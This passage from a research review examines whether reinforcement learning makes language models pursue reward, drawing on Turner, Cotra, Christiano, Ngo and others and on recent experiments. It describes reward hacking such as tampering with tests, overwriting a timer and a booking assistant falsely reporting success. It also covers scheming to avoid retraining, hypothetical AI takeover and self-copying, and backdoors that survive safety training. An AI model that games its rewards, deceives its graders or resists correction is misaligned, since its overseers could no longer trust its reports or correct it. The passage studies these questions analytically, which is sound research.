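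Lukas Finnveden replied that this is plausible if reward and task completion differ greatly only when the agent seizes control of the reward, but less plausible if the agent can almost always score slightly higher by considering what the human will like. Byrnes agreed, other things being equal, but said details of the algorithm could still favor the slightly lower-scoring policy. The exploration argument is therefore much stronger for reward tampering, which an agent may never try, than for flattery, which it tries constantly.

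A reader pointed out that the theory of deceptive models predicts the opposite of the raspberry story. Under that theory, an agent that loves raspberries would eat the blueberry so that training would leave its love of raspberries alone. Byrnes thought the answer depends on how training works. An agent keeps its values by scoring well if updates come at the end of episodes and favor whole policies, but if updates come continuously and strengthen particular desires, it does so by avoiding experiences that would strengthen other desires. In the first case, the agent seeks reward as a means of keeping its values, which is the instrumental approval-seeking that worries people who write about scheming.

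### Evolution and brains

Turner's best-known argument is that evolution selected humans for genetic fitness but didn't produce humans who try to maximize it. So selecting agents for reward doesn't by itself imply that the resulting agents will optimize reward.

This shows that the conclusion doesn't follow by definition, but one counterexample is weak evidence about how often selection for something produces agents that want it. Christiano answered that if one policy scores better than another, that is a strong initial reason to expect training to find it. Turner replied that this explains why training should find the policy, but not how it would. Christiano also noted that people care a good deal about having thriving grandchildren, and he expected further selection to strengthen this desire.

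Cotra can accept the evolutionary argument, and she makes the same comparison herself. The argument counts against the claim that Alex will want reward, but not against her conclusion, because she expects most of the other motives Alex might acquire to lead to takeover too.

Turner's other comparison is with learning within a human lifetime. People learn partly from reward signals in the brain, yet they mostly come to care about things like their friends or their dogs, and few would give these up to have the signal stimulated directly. Christiano doubted that this tells us much, since many things besides reinforcement learning, including the fear of death, shape human desires. The human evidence is also mixed. In a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza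 than eat pizza without the pleasure. That preference looks a lot like his test for a reward optimizer, although he adds that he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's learning signal.

### Selecting for what accompanies reward

Turner's red-goal example supports another argument. If selection for reward equally favors whatever always accompanies reward, a high score is no special reason to expect a reward optimizer. One commenter on the essay called this an identifiability gap, meaning that many kinds of thinking fit the same record of rewards, so we need some further reason to expect a particular one.

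The argument is sound under Turner's condition that the agent gets reward if and only if it reaches the goal. He assumes this for simplicity, but Cotra's incentive premise contradicts it. In the earlier example with fifty environments, two mistaken graders were enough for selection to favor predicting the grader over obedience, but a mixture of obedience and two special habits scored as well as predicting the grader. When grading is imperfect, pursuing reward scores better than doing the intended task, but many other behaviors can score as well as pursuing reward.

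Turner considered a brief version of the breadth argument in 2022, when he noticed that varied training might matter. If an agent solves mazes and writes sonnets, both tasks could strengthen its tendency to think about reward, while only the mazes would strengthen its skill at mazes. He answered by repeating that reward is only one of the motives that could produce the rewarded behavior. That is true, but it leaves open which of them spreads fastest across tasks.

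### Agents that plan

Some reinforcement learning systems do search for reward. A model-based agent predicts the outcomes of its possible actions and picks an action with a good predicted outcome, while a model-free agent repeats what has worked. If someone moves a mouse's cheese, the mouse has to find the old spot empty a few times before it looks elsewhere, but a person who hears that the cheese has moved can go straight to the new spot.

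In the mid-2010s many of the most celebrated systems contained a component that looked for actions with high estimated reward. A contributor to the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* gives AlphaGo as an example. While searching through possible moves, it selects

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\big(Q(s_t,a)+u(s_t,a)\big),$$

where $Q$ is the estimated chance of winning after move $a$ and $u$ is a bonus for moves that it has explored less. The estimates combine a network's predictions with the results of games played out to the end, scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The same contributor mentions best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and a program returns the one that the reward model scores highest. This system optimizes the reward model's score even if the language model inside it has no interest in scores.

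A note added to Turner's essay in September 2023 limits it to model-free policy-gradient methods, the kind developers use on language models. The writer Gwern argues in *When is reward ever the optimization target* that the objection fails even there, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that has learned to plan. In his example, one of two levers gives a reward. A simple network with no input, trained by policy gradient, learns to pull the left lever. If the experimenter then stops training and moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left indefinitely. It learned an action that used to bring reward, as Turner would predict.

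Gwern then keeps the same training algorithm but gives the network a memory and feeds it the history of its rewards. This time the experimenter switches the levers repeatedly during training, and the network learns to infer where the reward is. Once training ends and the weights are fixed, the network still responds to a switch by pulling the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, and then moving to the other one.

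A calculation shows why the network might wait for about five failures before trying the other lever. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the odds that the levers have just switched are 1 to 1,000. A failure is four times as likely if they have switched, so each failure multiplies the odds by four. After four failures the odds are 256 to 1,000. After five they are 1,024 to 1,000, and the other lever is more likely to give a reward. The policy-gradient formula doesn't include this calculation, but training with it reinforces behavior that matches the result.

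This is a good answer to anyone who argues from the form of the algorithm alone, because it shows that an algorithm that uses reward as a multiplier can still produce an agent that seeks reward. But the example is limited evidence about language models. The network receives its rewards as input, whereas a language model usually doesn't see its score during an episode, although it may see test results or a user's reaction. The lever game also has no task apart from getting reward, so we can't tell from it what the network would do if doing the task and getting reward required different actions.

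Turner and Gwern disagreed about AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, for a similar reason. Turner said the search relies on a learned evaluation of positions, so the system as a whole may pursue something that went with reward in the past, such as winning or capturing pieces. Gwern replied that longer search corrects the network's errors. Game programs of this type will give up pieces or territory to make a narrow win safer, because they are rewarded for winning, regardless of the margin. Gwern seems right that search removes cruder goals such as capturing pieces. But in chess the reward is winning, which is also the task, so we can't tell from AlphaZero's play whether it pursues reward or pursues winning.

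So training sometimes produces agents that plan toward a goal. Gwern expects that goal to be reward if the agent is intelligent and knows enough, while Turner expects it to be whatever the agent learned to care about first. The form of the algorithm doesn't show which of them is right.

### A prediction about behavior

Cotra and Christiano also reply that their prediction doesn't depend on a claim about the model's thoughts. Cotra lists as a key inference that, as human control fades, Alex would try to take over "whether it's 'motivated' by reward or something else". Christiano argues that if developers have selected a policy that finds creative ways to get high reward across a very broad range of tasks, one of the safest predictions about its behavior in a new situation is that it will get high reward. We can predict this without looking inside the network, just as we can expect a chess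 champion to win again without knowing their motives.

Ryan Greenblatt similarly thinks Cotra's argument would survive if she replaced the word "reward" with "the thing that resulted in reinforcement". Turner disagrees. He thinks it would be harder to justify singling out this hypothesis about how an AI will generalize without the suggestive word.

The behavioral prediction is sound for situations that resemble training, except that trained agents often miss rewards that are hard to find. An agent that could earn an enormous score by performing 300 precise actions in a row will probably never discover this. The prediction is weaker where it isn't clear what "reward" refers to. A critic asked Christiano to imagine an AI that copies itself to another server, after which the original laboratory blows up. The register that stored the reward no longer exists and nobody is training the AI, so what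 would count as high reward? Christiano accepted that such cases are ambiguous, but said that in a typical deployment "reward" clearly means the score the episode would get if developers selected it for training. He also thought that other readings of the word would mostly lead to the same bad outcome.

Turner's definition of a reward optimizer is also about behavior, since it depends on what an agent chooses and doesn't require an internal representation of reward. So the two sides disagree largely about what a policy will do when getting reward and doing the task diverge in a way it never met in training. Cotra has acknowledged that her story requires a policy to generalize to such a case. No update in the lab directly rewards Alex for seizing a datacenter, so Alex would have to work out for itself that seizing one now brings more reward than obeying. She thinks this is likely because developers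 will want models that can solve new problems, and because training will have directed that ability toward getting reward or something close to it.

### What Turner withdrew

In 2025 Turner returned to the subject because people kept asking whether cheating by language models had proved him wrong. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he says it hasn't, because he classes that cheating as specification gaming, but he withdraws one of his original arguments.

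In the withdrawn argument, Turner reasoned that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system began seeking it early in reinforcement learning. But at that stage the system wouldn't know what reward was, so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. By the time the system learned about reward, it would already care about other things. Similarly, people come to value their friends and interests long before they hear about the brain's reward system.

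Language models understand the concept of reward before their first reinforcement learning episode, because their pretraining data includes thousands of descriptions of reward, reward functions and AIs that pursue reward. Turner says he didn't understand language models deeply in 2022 and was picturing a robot that learns from scratch while someone presses a button. He noted at the time that he hadn't analyzed what pretraining would change.

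In the example with two features, the reward feature no longer has to be 0 at the first update. If a model writes "the grader will probably check for comments" and then scores well, the update strengthens that line of thought along with everything else that led to the answer. Turner's first two premises help explain this, since they describe a mechanism that strengthens whatever thinking preceded a high score, and a pretrained model's thinking may include thoughts about the grader. The earlier comparison with the blue wall also becomes weaker, because thoughts about the wall don't help a robot put away trash, but thoughts about the grader can raise a model's score wherever the grader's taste differs from the user's request.

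The retraction removes a reason for thinking that models couldn't become reward optimizers, but it doesn't show that they will.

Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models learn about reward early. Pretrained models also learn the stereotype that clever AIs are always after reward, and a model that comes to see itself as a clever AI might act it out. Alignment has also turned out to be easier than he expected, so it should be easy to deliberately make a model prioritize reward. A developer could tell it to, or could instruct the model to maximize its numerical reward while it generates training examples, then train it on those examples with the instruction removed.

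### What he still maintains

Turner's 2025 essay divides the original position into three claims: the definition of reward does not make it an agent's goal, reward functions in realistic settings do not represent goals, and systems trained by reinforcement learning won't primarily try to optimize the reward signal. He stands by the first two whatever experiments show. The third is a prediction, and he thinks the evidence so far supports it, citing an Anthropic experiment in which Claude almost never edited its own reward function.

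The first claim is correct, and few of his critics now deny it, though he quotes the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio as someone who still reasons as if it were false. Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, thinks that paper already contained the basic point, since it explains how a system trained on one objective can end up pursuing another. The second claim is partly a matter of vocabulary. Van Merwijk saw no practical difference between calling reward an objective that works only by reinforcing computations and not calling it an objective at all.

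Turner applied the prediction, which is the part that experiments can test, to OpenAI research in which models learned to cheat during training. Writing under his forum name, TurnTrout, he granted that the results "kinda" show optimization for reward, but said that the AI was optimizing for things like passing the tests. He also objected to an analogy with people who cheat for money, because those people want money from the start, while a model is at first only updated by its reward.

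Turner has proposed conditions under which he would accept that training had produced a reward optimizer. A peer-reviewed paper, a technical report from a major lab or a credible replication would have to describe a system trained by reinforcement learning that does all of the following:

1. Given a clear choice, it takes a higher reward signal without completing the task over completing the task without a higher signal. It does so more than 70% of the time across diverse kinds of task.
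2. It learned this from standard reinforcement learning. Nobody instructed it to maximize reward or fine-tuned it on demonstrations of reward maximization.
3. It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering the reward function, changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task doesn't count.

Turner's second prediction is that training will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, under a stricter definition meant to rule out imitation. At least one of three things must also be true: the result appears in a model whose training data contained no text about AI, it survives the reliable removal of stereotypes about badly behaved AIs, or a credible analysis traces it to reinforcement learning alone.

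### Whether anyone has met the test

As of early December 2026, no published result appears to meet all the conditions. The closest evidence concerns models that adapt to their graders, but it doesn't test the choice in the first condition. A model that deletes its comments because the grader penalizes them is reward-seeking in OpenAI's sense, but it may still not seek a high score for a function that doesn't work.

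*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* comes closer to meeting the condition about standard training, because its model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers concluded that the model had learned many context-specific tricks, along with "some light drive" to use them instead of trying honestly. It sometimes found new tricks in new environments, but it didn't acquire a general disposition, and a light drive is well short of a reliable preference across diverse tasks.

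Other research looks for changes inside a model before it visibly cheats. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) study what they call a learned precursor to reward hacking. Finding a representation of reward inside a network would weaken the argument that training has no reason to build one, but it wouldn't meet Turner's test, which depends on what a model chooses.

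Some older results labeled "specification gaming" meet the third condition better than that label suggests. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant told customers that a failed booking had succeeded, deceiving whoever assigned its reward and getting the reward without completing the task. But its booking tool always failed, so it could not have completed the task, and the experiment tested only one kind of task with simulated users.

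The example also shows that the test is hard to apply when a person does the grading, because deceiving that person is both a way to influence the reward signal and an ordinary way to game a task. Readers of Turner's 2025 essay raised a similar case, in which an AI told to minimize a program's running time overwrote the timer to return zero. One reader thought this looked like real reward optimization. Another considered the timer an input to the reward function, like a camera, rather than part of it, so overwriting it would be a kind of specification gaming.

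A model could pass the test without valuing reward for its own sake. For example, a schemer might take the reward and leave the task undone if a high score protected it from retraining. A model could also fail for uninformative reasons, such as suspecting a trap and choosing the task to look good. The test measures only which option a model prefers when it must choose between the reward and the task, while Turner's original claim was about what agents intrinsically value.

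Even a clear failure would not refute much of Cotra's argument. One reader of the 2025 essay described OpenAI's o3 as wanting to "solve the task" in certain coding contexts. The reader used "the task" to mean something closer to what earns reward than to what the user intended, which included tampering with test code. The reader doubted that o3 would short-circuit its own reward if it could, but worried that a stronger version of this tendency could make reinforcement learning unsafe for much the same reasons.

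What developers should do depends on which kind of model they have. If it pursues the reward number itself, they need to secure the computers that store and process that number. That security won't help much if the model instead pursues passing tests and pleasing graders, and the quality of the grading matters more. Another reader asked why the difference would matter after release, when there is usually no reward signal to overwrite. The answer was that future models may keep learning while people use them, so the signal would still be there.

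## Second reply: learned values stay tied to what was rewarded

In 2022, Turner and Quintin Pope proposed shard theory as an answer to what reinforcement learning normally produces, if not an agent that wants reward. They meant it mainly to explain how people come to value things, but expected it to apply to neural networks too. On this account, a model trained on many tasks comes to value many separate things that were present when it earned reward, such as users' problems getting solved. Approval might be one of them, but there would be no particular reason to expect the model to value it most.

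### How shards form

A shard is an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain circumstances. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research center where Turner was then a postdoc, uses friendship as an example. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or to tell a joke. After many such moments, the person has a lasting inclination to seek the friend's company, which becomes active when they think about the friend.

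Shards can start as reflexes and become more sophisticated. In Pope and Turner's main example, a baby enjoys juice and learns to grab a juice pouch within reach. Later the baby learns to move around to find one, and eventually favors any plan that it expects to end in juice. Shards differ from the simple habits of the habit-driven coding model described earlier mainly because they can use everything the agent knows about the world to make plans. The baby's plans are still aimed at juice, not at reward.

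When several shards are active at once, each makes some plans more likely and others less. Pope and Turner call this "bidding". One reader compared it to the brain of the lamprey, a primitive fish, where separate regions handle fleeing, mating and tracking prey. Each region sends a signal to the striatum, which gives control of the muscles to the region with the strongest signal.

Shard theory's prediction for a model trained on human feedback depends on what the model was thinking about when it did something that scored well. Several values could grow from the same rewards:

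| Behavior that earns reward | Value the developer wants | Other values that could form |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers | Solving the user's problem | Getting thanks, sounding confident |
| Honest reports | Telling people what happened | Writing reports that readers believe |
| Working code | Programs that do their job | Passing tests |

A model could acquire all of these in different strengths, and the situation would determine which ones affected its behavior. It might be eager for thanks in conversation but care only about passing tests when writing code. Cotra's approval-seeker, by contrast, would pursue the same goal in every situation.

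Shard theory still has no mathematical definition of a shard, so it is hard to predict how many a network will have or how strong each will be. One researcher complained that most of its true claims were already familiar from neuroscience and from theories that treat the mind as a collection of agents. *shard theory is it true for humans*, a 2024 review, compares the theory with research on learning and finds that its emphasis on context fits well with conditioning, but that it doesn't address top-down influences, which may make value learning less local. For example, a person can read a book of philosophy and change their mind about what matters in situations they have never been in. If a language model can do the same, a general idea such as "I am an honest assistant" or "I am an AI that wants high scores" could affect its behavior in situations where no reward ever reinforced it.

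### Why an agent might keep its first goals

Turner combined shard theory with a claim about timing. An agent that comes to care about the task early in training has reason not to become an agent that cares about reward, because the new agent would do less of what the present one values. His *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* describes how this might happen to an AI that its developers want to love diamonds. (He chose diamonds to avoid the difficulty of saying what humans value.)

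1. Pretraining gives the network a concept of diamonds. The trainers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching other objects that they put in the same place.
2. The network doesn't yet know about its training, so it can't fake an interest in diamonds. The updates change what it really approaches.
3. The tasks get harder, from walking to a diamond, to winning simulated games of chess, to solving real-world mazes, but each ends with a diamond and a reward. Each task strengthens skills of its own, and all of them strengthen the interest in diamonds.
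4. The agent eventually understands how training changes it. It predicts that losing its interest in diamonds would lead to fewer diamonds, so it avoids experiences that would have this effect.

Two different mechanisms protect the goal. In step 3 the agent does nothing to defend it. Pursuing diamonds already earns the available reward, so a rival motive would add little and training is unlikely to produce one. In step 4 the agent protects the goal deliberately. A coding agent that cared about working programs might similarly decline to overwrite a test, because being rewarded for overwriting it would make the agent care more about passing tests and less about working programs.

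Turner's story depends on conditions that human-feedback training doesn't meet. His AI develops only a weak desire for human approval because approval caused few of its rewards. When people grade most of the work, approval causes most of the rewards, and by Turner's own reasoning the desire could become strong. He also allows for trainers who occasionally reward the wrong thing, but Cotra's argument is about mistakes that happen repeatedly in the same direction.

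Another problem is that a language model has read about training before reinforcement learning begins, as Turner acknowledged in 2025, whereas the trainers in the diamond story finish shaping the AI's main value before it learns about training. If a language model protects any values, they may be the ones it brought from pretraining.

It also isn't clear how a model in training could protect its values honestly. The developers choose the tasks, so the model can't avoid the ones that would change its values. Its remaining option is to score well, which in a badly graded task means playing the training game.

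Turner has suggested a stranger method. Reinforcement strengthens the thoughts an agent actually had, so an agent could in principle keep its values by having the right thoughts when the reward arrives. He imagines a kidnapper who tries to turn a victim into an addict by stimulating their reward circuitry. If the victim could vividly imagine saving a puppy at that moment, the experience would strengthen kindness instead. A reader replied that this could work only if such events were rare and predictable. If they were common, the agent would have to detach its thinking from reality so often that it would be useless. This objection applies to grading mistakes, which are common in training.

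A milder version may already occur without any plan. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in users who rewarded it, and it usually justified its advice as good for the user. If that reasoning was sincere, training strengthened the thought "I am helping" together with the bad advice, so the model kept a value it called helpfulness while the behavior attached to it changed.

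Values can also change too gradually for an agent to resist. Turner gives the example of Alice, an atheist who is dating a religious man, Rick. She wants Rick to be happy and to like her, but she would refuse to convert just to please him. She agrees to go to church with him, telling herself that it is respectful and interesting. She enjoys it, grows attached to church, and eventually converts. Her desire for approval has gradually changed her other values. Turner suggests that one part of her mind hides a plan to convert from the rest. A reader thought no plan was necessary, since each small step could appeal to her for its own reasons.

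Even a perfectly preserved goal may be the wrong one. *Value drift threat models* imagines an AI with a thousand shards, one of which happens to match human values exactly, and argues that this isn't enough to make us safe, because the thousand shards together once produced behavior that optimized the training metric. In Turner's diamond story, the AI keeps its love of diamonds, bides its time and kills everyone. Turner counts this as a success, because the only aim was to get an AI that makes diamonds. The claim that early goals persist is therefore relevant to whether a model will come to want approval, but it is not evidence that the model will leave people in control.

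### Is reward a natural thing to want?

Richard Ngo objected to Cotra's essay on related grounds, though he didn't go as far as Turner. He thought reward-seeking was worth taking seriously because developers reinforce policies for getting high reward. But he thought people had given it too much attention and that reward would be a hard goal to learn.

His first argument, which also underlay his comparison of reward with genes, was that a policy never sees its reward during an episode. Another participant added that when a policy chooses an action, the reward for that action doesn't exist yet and may depend on later events. A finish line or an opponent's exposed king is already observable, so training can tie the choice to it directly. Reward could still become the main goal if the model learned to predict it accurately before learning to value anything else.

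Christiano answered that people can want a legacy they will never see, but he also questioned whether reward is a remote concept. He argued that reward is part of the data that training uses and plays as central a role as anything the policy observes. Some training methods also teach the network to predict its reward. He saw no general reason why models should find it easier to want things they observe than things that training selects for, and wondered whether he and Ngo had different intuitions.

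Language models weaken Ngo's argument somewhat, because they can often predict from the start of reinforcement learning what a grader will like. A model can use that prediction when it chooses its words, but it doesn't yet have the reward. This makes the grader's opinion a more natural goal than the reward number in the training software.

Ngo's second argument was that "reward" means little outside training. A deployed model that wanted reward would presumably try to persuade people to add its conversations to the training data, since it would otherwise receive no reward for them. That behavior would be strange and easy to notice. Christiano replied that training discourages it, because a model that gives up reward to get an episode selected does worse on the episodes that developers train on. Training favors a policy that takes the actions that would score best if developers used the current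 episode.

Ngo offered a counterexample in which developers credibly tell a model that they will train on an episode only if the model misbehaves badly in it. A model that maximized its reward given selection would apparently have to misbehave just enough for the episode to be selected. Christiano answered that developers would give the misbehavior a low score, so training would make it less common. The model would learn to ignore its effect on selection and act as if the episode were already in the training data. He admitted that the resulting goal is hard to sum up in an English sentence.

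Christiano's argument is stronger than Ngo's here. He describes a coherent goal that a model could carry from training into deployment, and it doesn't produce the odd behavior Ngo expected. But the goal's coherence doesn't show that a network would learn it.

Ngo later made his position more precise by distinguishing three kinds of goal:

- Some long-term goal other than reward, which leads the model to pursue reward as a means.
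- Reward for its own sake, within the current episode.
- Reward for its own sake, over the long term.

He found the first two plausible and doubted the third. Once a model has learned what reward is, he argued, it can easily adopt reward-seeking as a strategy, because strategies change with new information, but its ultimate goals should change more slowly. He compared this to people who might one day make thousands of clones of themselves, more likely for some further purpose than out of a basic desire to spread their genes. He also thought the concept of reward extends less naturally to large scales than a concept like making money.

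Christiano had suggested that training could give models the long-term ambition they otherwise lacked. Developers would penalize a model that grabbed power for the sake of one episode, which would leave a model that grabbed power and kept it. Ngo replied that a few such incidents would have little effect compared with the rest of training, and might only teach the model a specific rule against taking over datacenters. He left open the possibility that a model could start by pursuing reward as a means and gradually come to want it for its own sake.

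Ngo's doubt therefore concerns one version of reward-seeking, and his first kind of goal is close to what other writers call scheming. He also disagreed with Cotra that a reward-maximizing AI is, in a sense, the best case. Her reason was that people would have even less influence over an AI with any other motive. Ngo replied that models might simply learn human values, which he called "not that implausible".

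Cotra and Turner give similar odds that a model would care about reward, and differ mostly about whether reward would dominate its decisions. Cotra put the chance that a model would care about some version of reward at about 50%. Turner thought it about 60% likely that agents would care about reward at least somewhat for its own sake, but only 2 to 5% likely that reward, or something very close to it, would be the main basis of their decisions.

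Ngo's question is how much training a model needs before it learns a goal that is only abstractly connected to what it observes. As long as a policy can still improve in many easy ways, it will learn simpler goals first. Christiano agreed that nobody knew whether reward-seeking would appear before AI was capable enough to take over alignment research from people.

### How much people tell us

Turner thinks the best evidence comes from people. The activity of certain dopamine neurons closely matches the difference between expected and actual reward, a quantity used in reinforcement learning. When experimenters stimulate these signals artificially, animals change their behavior as the theory predicts. But people care about much more than this signal, and Turner takes this as a sign that reinforcement learning tends to produce agents that care about the world.

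Christiano agreed that the brain uses reinforcement learning but thought people were very weak evidence of what reinforcement learning usually produces. Evolution selected animals for pursuing things in the outside world. If reinforcement alone had produced creatures that cared only about reward, evolution could have added other machinery until they cared about something more useful. People would then care about the world even if reinforcement learning usually produces agents that care only about reward.

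Bayes' rule shows how much depends on this. Let $W$ be the hypothesis that reinforcement learning usually produces agents that care about the world, $R$ the hypothesis that it usually produces agents that care about reward, and $E$ the observation that people care about the world. Then

$$\frac{P(W\mid E)}{P(R\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid W)}{P(E\mid R)}\times\frac{P(W)}{P(R)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the factor by which the observation should multiply the odds. Since $P(E\mid W)$ can't exceed 1, the factor can't exceed $1/P(E\mid R)$. If evolution would have made people care about the world 80% of the time even under $R$, the factor is at most $1/0.8=1.25$. (Christiano assigns the 80% to the other hypothesis in his comment, but his limit follows only if it belongs to $R$, which also fits the rest of his argument.) Christiano thought the real factor was smaller, and that the evidence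 should change the odds about neural networks by less than 10%.

Turner put $P(E\mid R)$ at about 0.2. He imagined an ancestor who cared only about the pleasant feelings that come from eating bread, having sex and watching a son's birth. Doing those things was usually the best way to get the feelings, so this person might have had about as many descendants as anyone else. In that case, natural selection would have done little to replace caring about reward with caring about things in the world.

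Someone asked whether such a person would die to save their children. Turner thought probably not, and conceded that this might count as one bit of evidence against his view. One bit would double the odds behind his estimate from 1:4 to 1:2, raising $P(E\mid R)$ to about a third.

| Probability that people would care about the world even under $R$ | Largest possible factor | Highest probability of $W$, starting from 50% |
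|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (Christiano) | 1.25 | 56% |
| 0.33 (Turner, after the concession) | 3 | 75% |
| 0.2 (Turner) | 5 | 83% |

Even the last row gives only an upper bound, and it describes reinforcement learning in general. Anyone applying it to language models has to lower it further because brains and networks differ. The human case gives Turner some support, but not enough to persuade someone who starts out convinced of the opposite.

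*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) proposes that human values are mostly concepts that people learn through language, by a process more like prediction than reward, and that reinforcement then helps connect those concepts to behavior. By its own account, the essay is almost certainly wrong in many details. If its main idea is right, people are weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning does on its own, but they are a closer match for language models, which also learn concepts from text before they are trained with rewards.

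A critic of shard theory pointed out that its account of human values resembles training on human feedback and seems to share its main flaw, because if a child fools people into approving of something, the approval reinforces the deception. Turner replied that if the theory is true, this kind of process is the only one known to have produced values that people can live with, so anyone who expects it to fail for AI has to identify a relevant difference between the two cases.

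One candidate is the ability of the judges. The critic suggested that deception stays manageable among people because they can't reliably fool each other. Another reader observed that people with bad intentions often give themselves away even when they know someone is assessing their character, and guessed that this is because humans have long lived among judges about as clever as themselves. A model much more capable than its graders would not face the same obstacle. This difference matters less while people can still supervise the model well, so the human comparison is more reassuring about the early part of Cotra's story than about the end.

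### What happens to a helpful drive

Cotra thinks it possible that training begins by giving a model a real desire to help people. She thinks this likelier than a random goal such as making paperclips, because a drive to help would raise reward early in training, before the model understood its situation. But she expects a model that helps people in a straightforward way to lose reward whenever graders prefer something else, so training would keep pushing it to give up the goal or stop acting on it. She expects the goal to survive only if the model learns to play the training game as well as possible, lying to people and manipulating them so that it can help them later.

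In the second case, the model behaves as it would with any other long-term goal. Cotra therefore sees no special reason to expect that the surviving goal will be kind. Many other drives also raise reward early on, such as a wish to finish tasks quickly, or low-level tendencies that no person would recognize as motives.

Cotra gives a similar answer to the suggestion that a model, like most people, might have moral rules against seizing power. People who obey such rules aren't usually under the near-total control of another group with different values. Someone under such control could rebel without being a psychopath. A model might likewise have a conscience and still revolt, perhaps while trying to limit the harm. Rules strong enough to keep it obedient in that position seem to her more like Stockholm syndrome than ordinary decency.

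The first half of her dilemma is less secure if values depend on context. In the earlier example with 50 environments, suppose helping scores 1 and the alternative scores 0 in 48 of them, while mistaken graders reverse the scores in the other two. The model starts out helping half the time. Let its tendency to help in each environment be the sum of a shared drive and an adjustment specific to that environment. Under the policy gradient, each accurate grader raises the shared drive by 0.25 and each mistaken one lowers it by 0.25, for a net change of +11.5. Each mistaken grader also lowers the adjustment for that grader's environment by 0.25.

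The model therefore becomes more helpful everywhere at first, even in the two environments where helping reduces its reward. It may become so reliably helpful that it never tries being unhelpful, and then the mistaken graders have nothing to reinforce. If it does keep trying, it can learn two exceptions and remain helpful elsewhere. Neither outcome is the general loss of helpfulness that Cotra describes, although she allows that gradient descent might get stuck at a benevolent strategy. The example leaves out the competing strategy of working out what each grader wants. If the model often does this, and the mistakes are varied enough, the exceptions could grow into a general motive.

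### Training a model's character

Developers now try to instill values deliberately through character training, which shapes the assistant's persona, including its apparent values and beliefs. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a critical part of how companies finish their models, though academic researchers had hardly studied it. The paper presents the first version that anyone can inspect and reuse. It combines Constitutional AI, in which written principles guide the training, with synthetic text in which the model reflects on itself.

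Maiya and colleagues looked for changes in the model's revealed preferences, meaning what it chooses rather than what it says about itself. They found clear changes across its whole character. Their method also shaped the persona more effectively than writing instructions into the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activations as it runs. A collection of narrow habits would not explain these results well, which supports the idea that training can give a model broad dispositions. The results are weaker evidence about whether the model seeks approval, because a model that had learned which character its trainers preferred would make many of the same choices.

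Character can also come from pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the amount of pretraining text about AI behaving well or badly. Every model then went through the same post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, but the models still differed afterward. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen extra text about well-behaved AI gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model pretrained on ordinary data.

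However, a model that had seen extra text about misbehaving AI also ended up less misaligned than the baseline models after post-training. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for later training to target, but they also found that adding such text in other ways caused lasting harm. So early traits can persist, but it is hard to predict from the data alone which direction they will take after further training.

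These results fit Turner's view that what a model learns first affects what it becomes. They don't test Cotra's claim that training gradually removes a good trait that lowers reward, because post-training in that experiment reduced misalignment and so favored the same behavior as the good trait. A closer test would give a model a helpful character and then train it for a long time with graders who regularly preferred something else. The rise in grader-following that Højmark and colleagues saw during training of OpenAI's o3 hints at how such a test might turn out, but that run included no safety training and wasn't designed to measure whether an existing value persisted.

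The evidence on how durable training is is mixed. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reviews evidence that the safety behavior developers add after pretraining is shallow. In one study, fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples undid it. Other work found that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a response, and that fine-tuned models tend to revert toward what they learned in pretraining. A value that ten examples can remove isn't protecting itself in the way Turner imagined. But the review also cites experiments in which researchers planted backdoors (hidden behaviors set off by a particular trigger) that survived imitation training, human-feedback training and even training designed to expose them.

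Shard theory is consistent with both findings. A backdoor depends on a context that later training may rarely reproduce, so training has few chances to weaken it. Ordinary safety behavior is active in the same contexts where someone fine-tunes against it. If so, a helpful character would last longest in situations graders never test and be most vulnerable in tasks where they repeatedly reward something else.

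## Experiments on whether trained models follow their graders

In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published an experiment that distinguishes following a grader from merely having habits that graders like. Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of one model opposite beliefs about what its grader rewards, then compared their behavior.

Cotra's argument implies that when a model's belief about its grader changes, its behavior will change to match, and will match more closely the longer the model has trained on varied tasks. Turner would expect some change, but not enough to outweigh the model's other aims very often. If shard theory is right, most trained behavior should stay the same, and any grader-following should appear mainly in situations that resemble training.

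### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The experiment uses choices in Python code that have no right answer, such as whether to build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with an explicit loop, and whether to put text in single or double quotes. Højmark and colleagues invented worlds in which these choices matter to the automatic program that grades code during OpenAI's training, to the people who use coding assistants, or to OpenAI's leadership. As a control, they added a fictional European law, the Digital Code Clarity Act, which a model has little reason to think about while coding.

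For each authority and preference, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents set in such a world, including blog posts, memos, news articles and academic papers. The researchers trained one copy of the model to predict the text of documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other to predict documents with the preferences swapped. They limited the documents to what the authorities want and avoided describing AI models that comply, since a model could imitate those descriptions.

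Both copies then write code for the same tasks. Let $R(G_f,D_{\neg f})$ be the rate at which a copy uses feature $f$ after learning that the grader $G$ prefers it and the other authority $D$ prefers the alternative. The measure is

$$\text{gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

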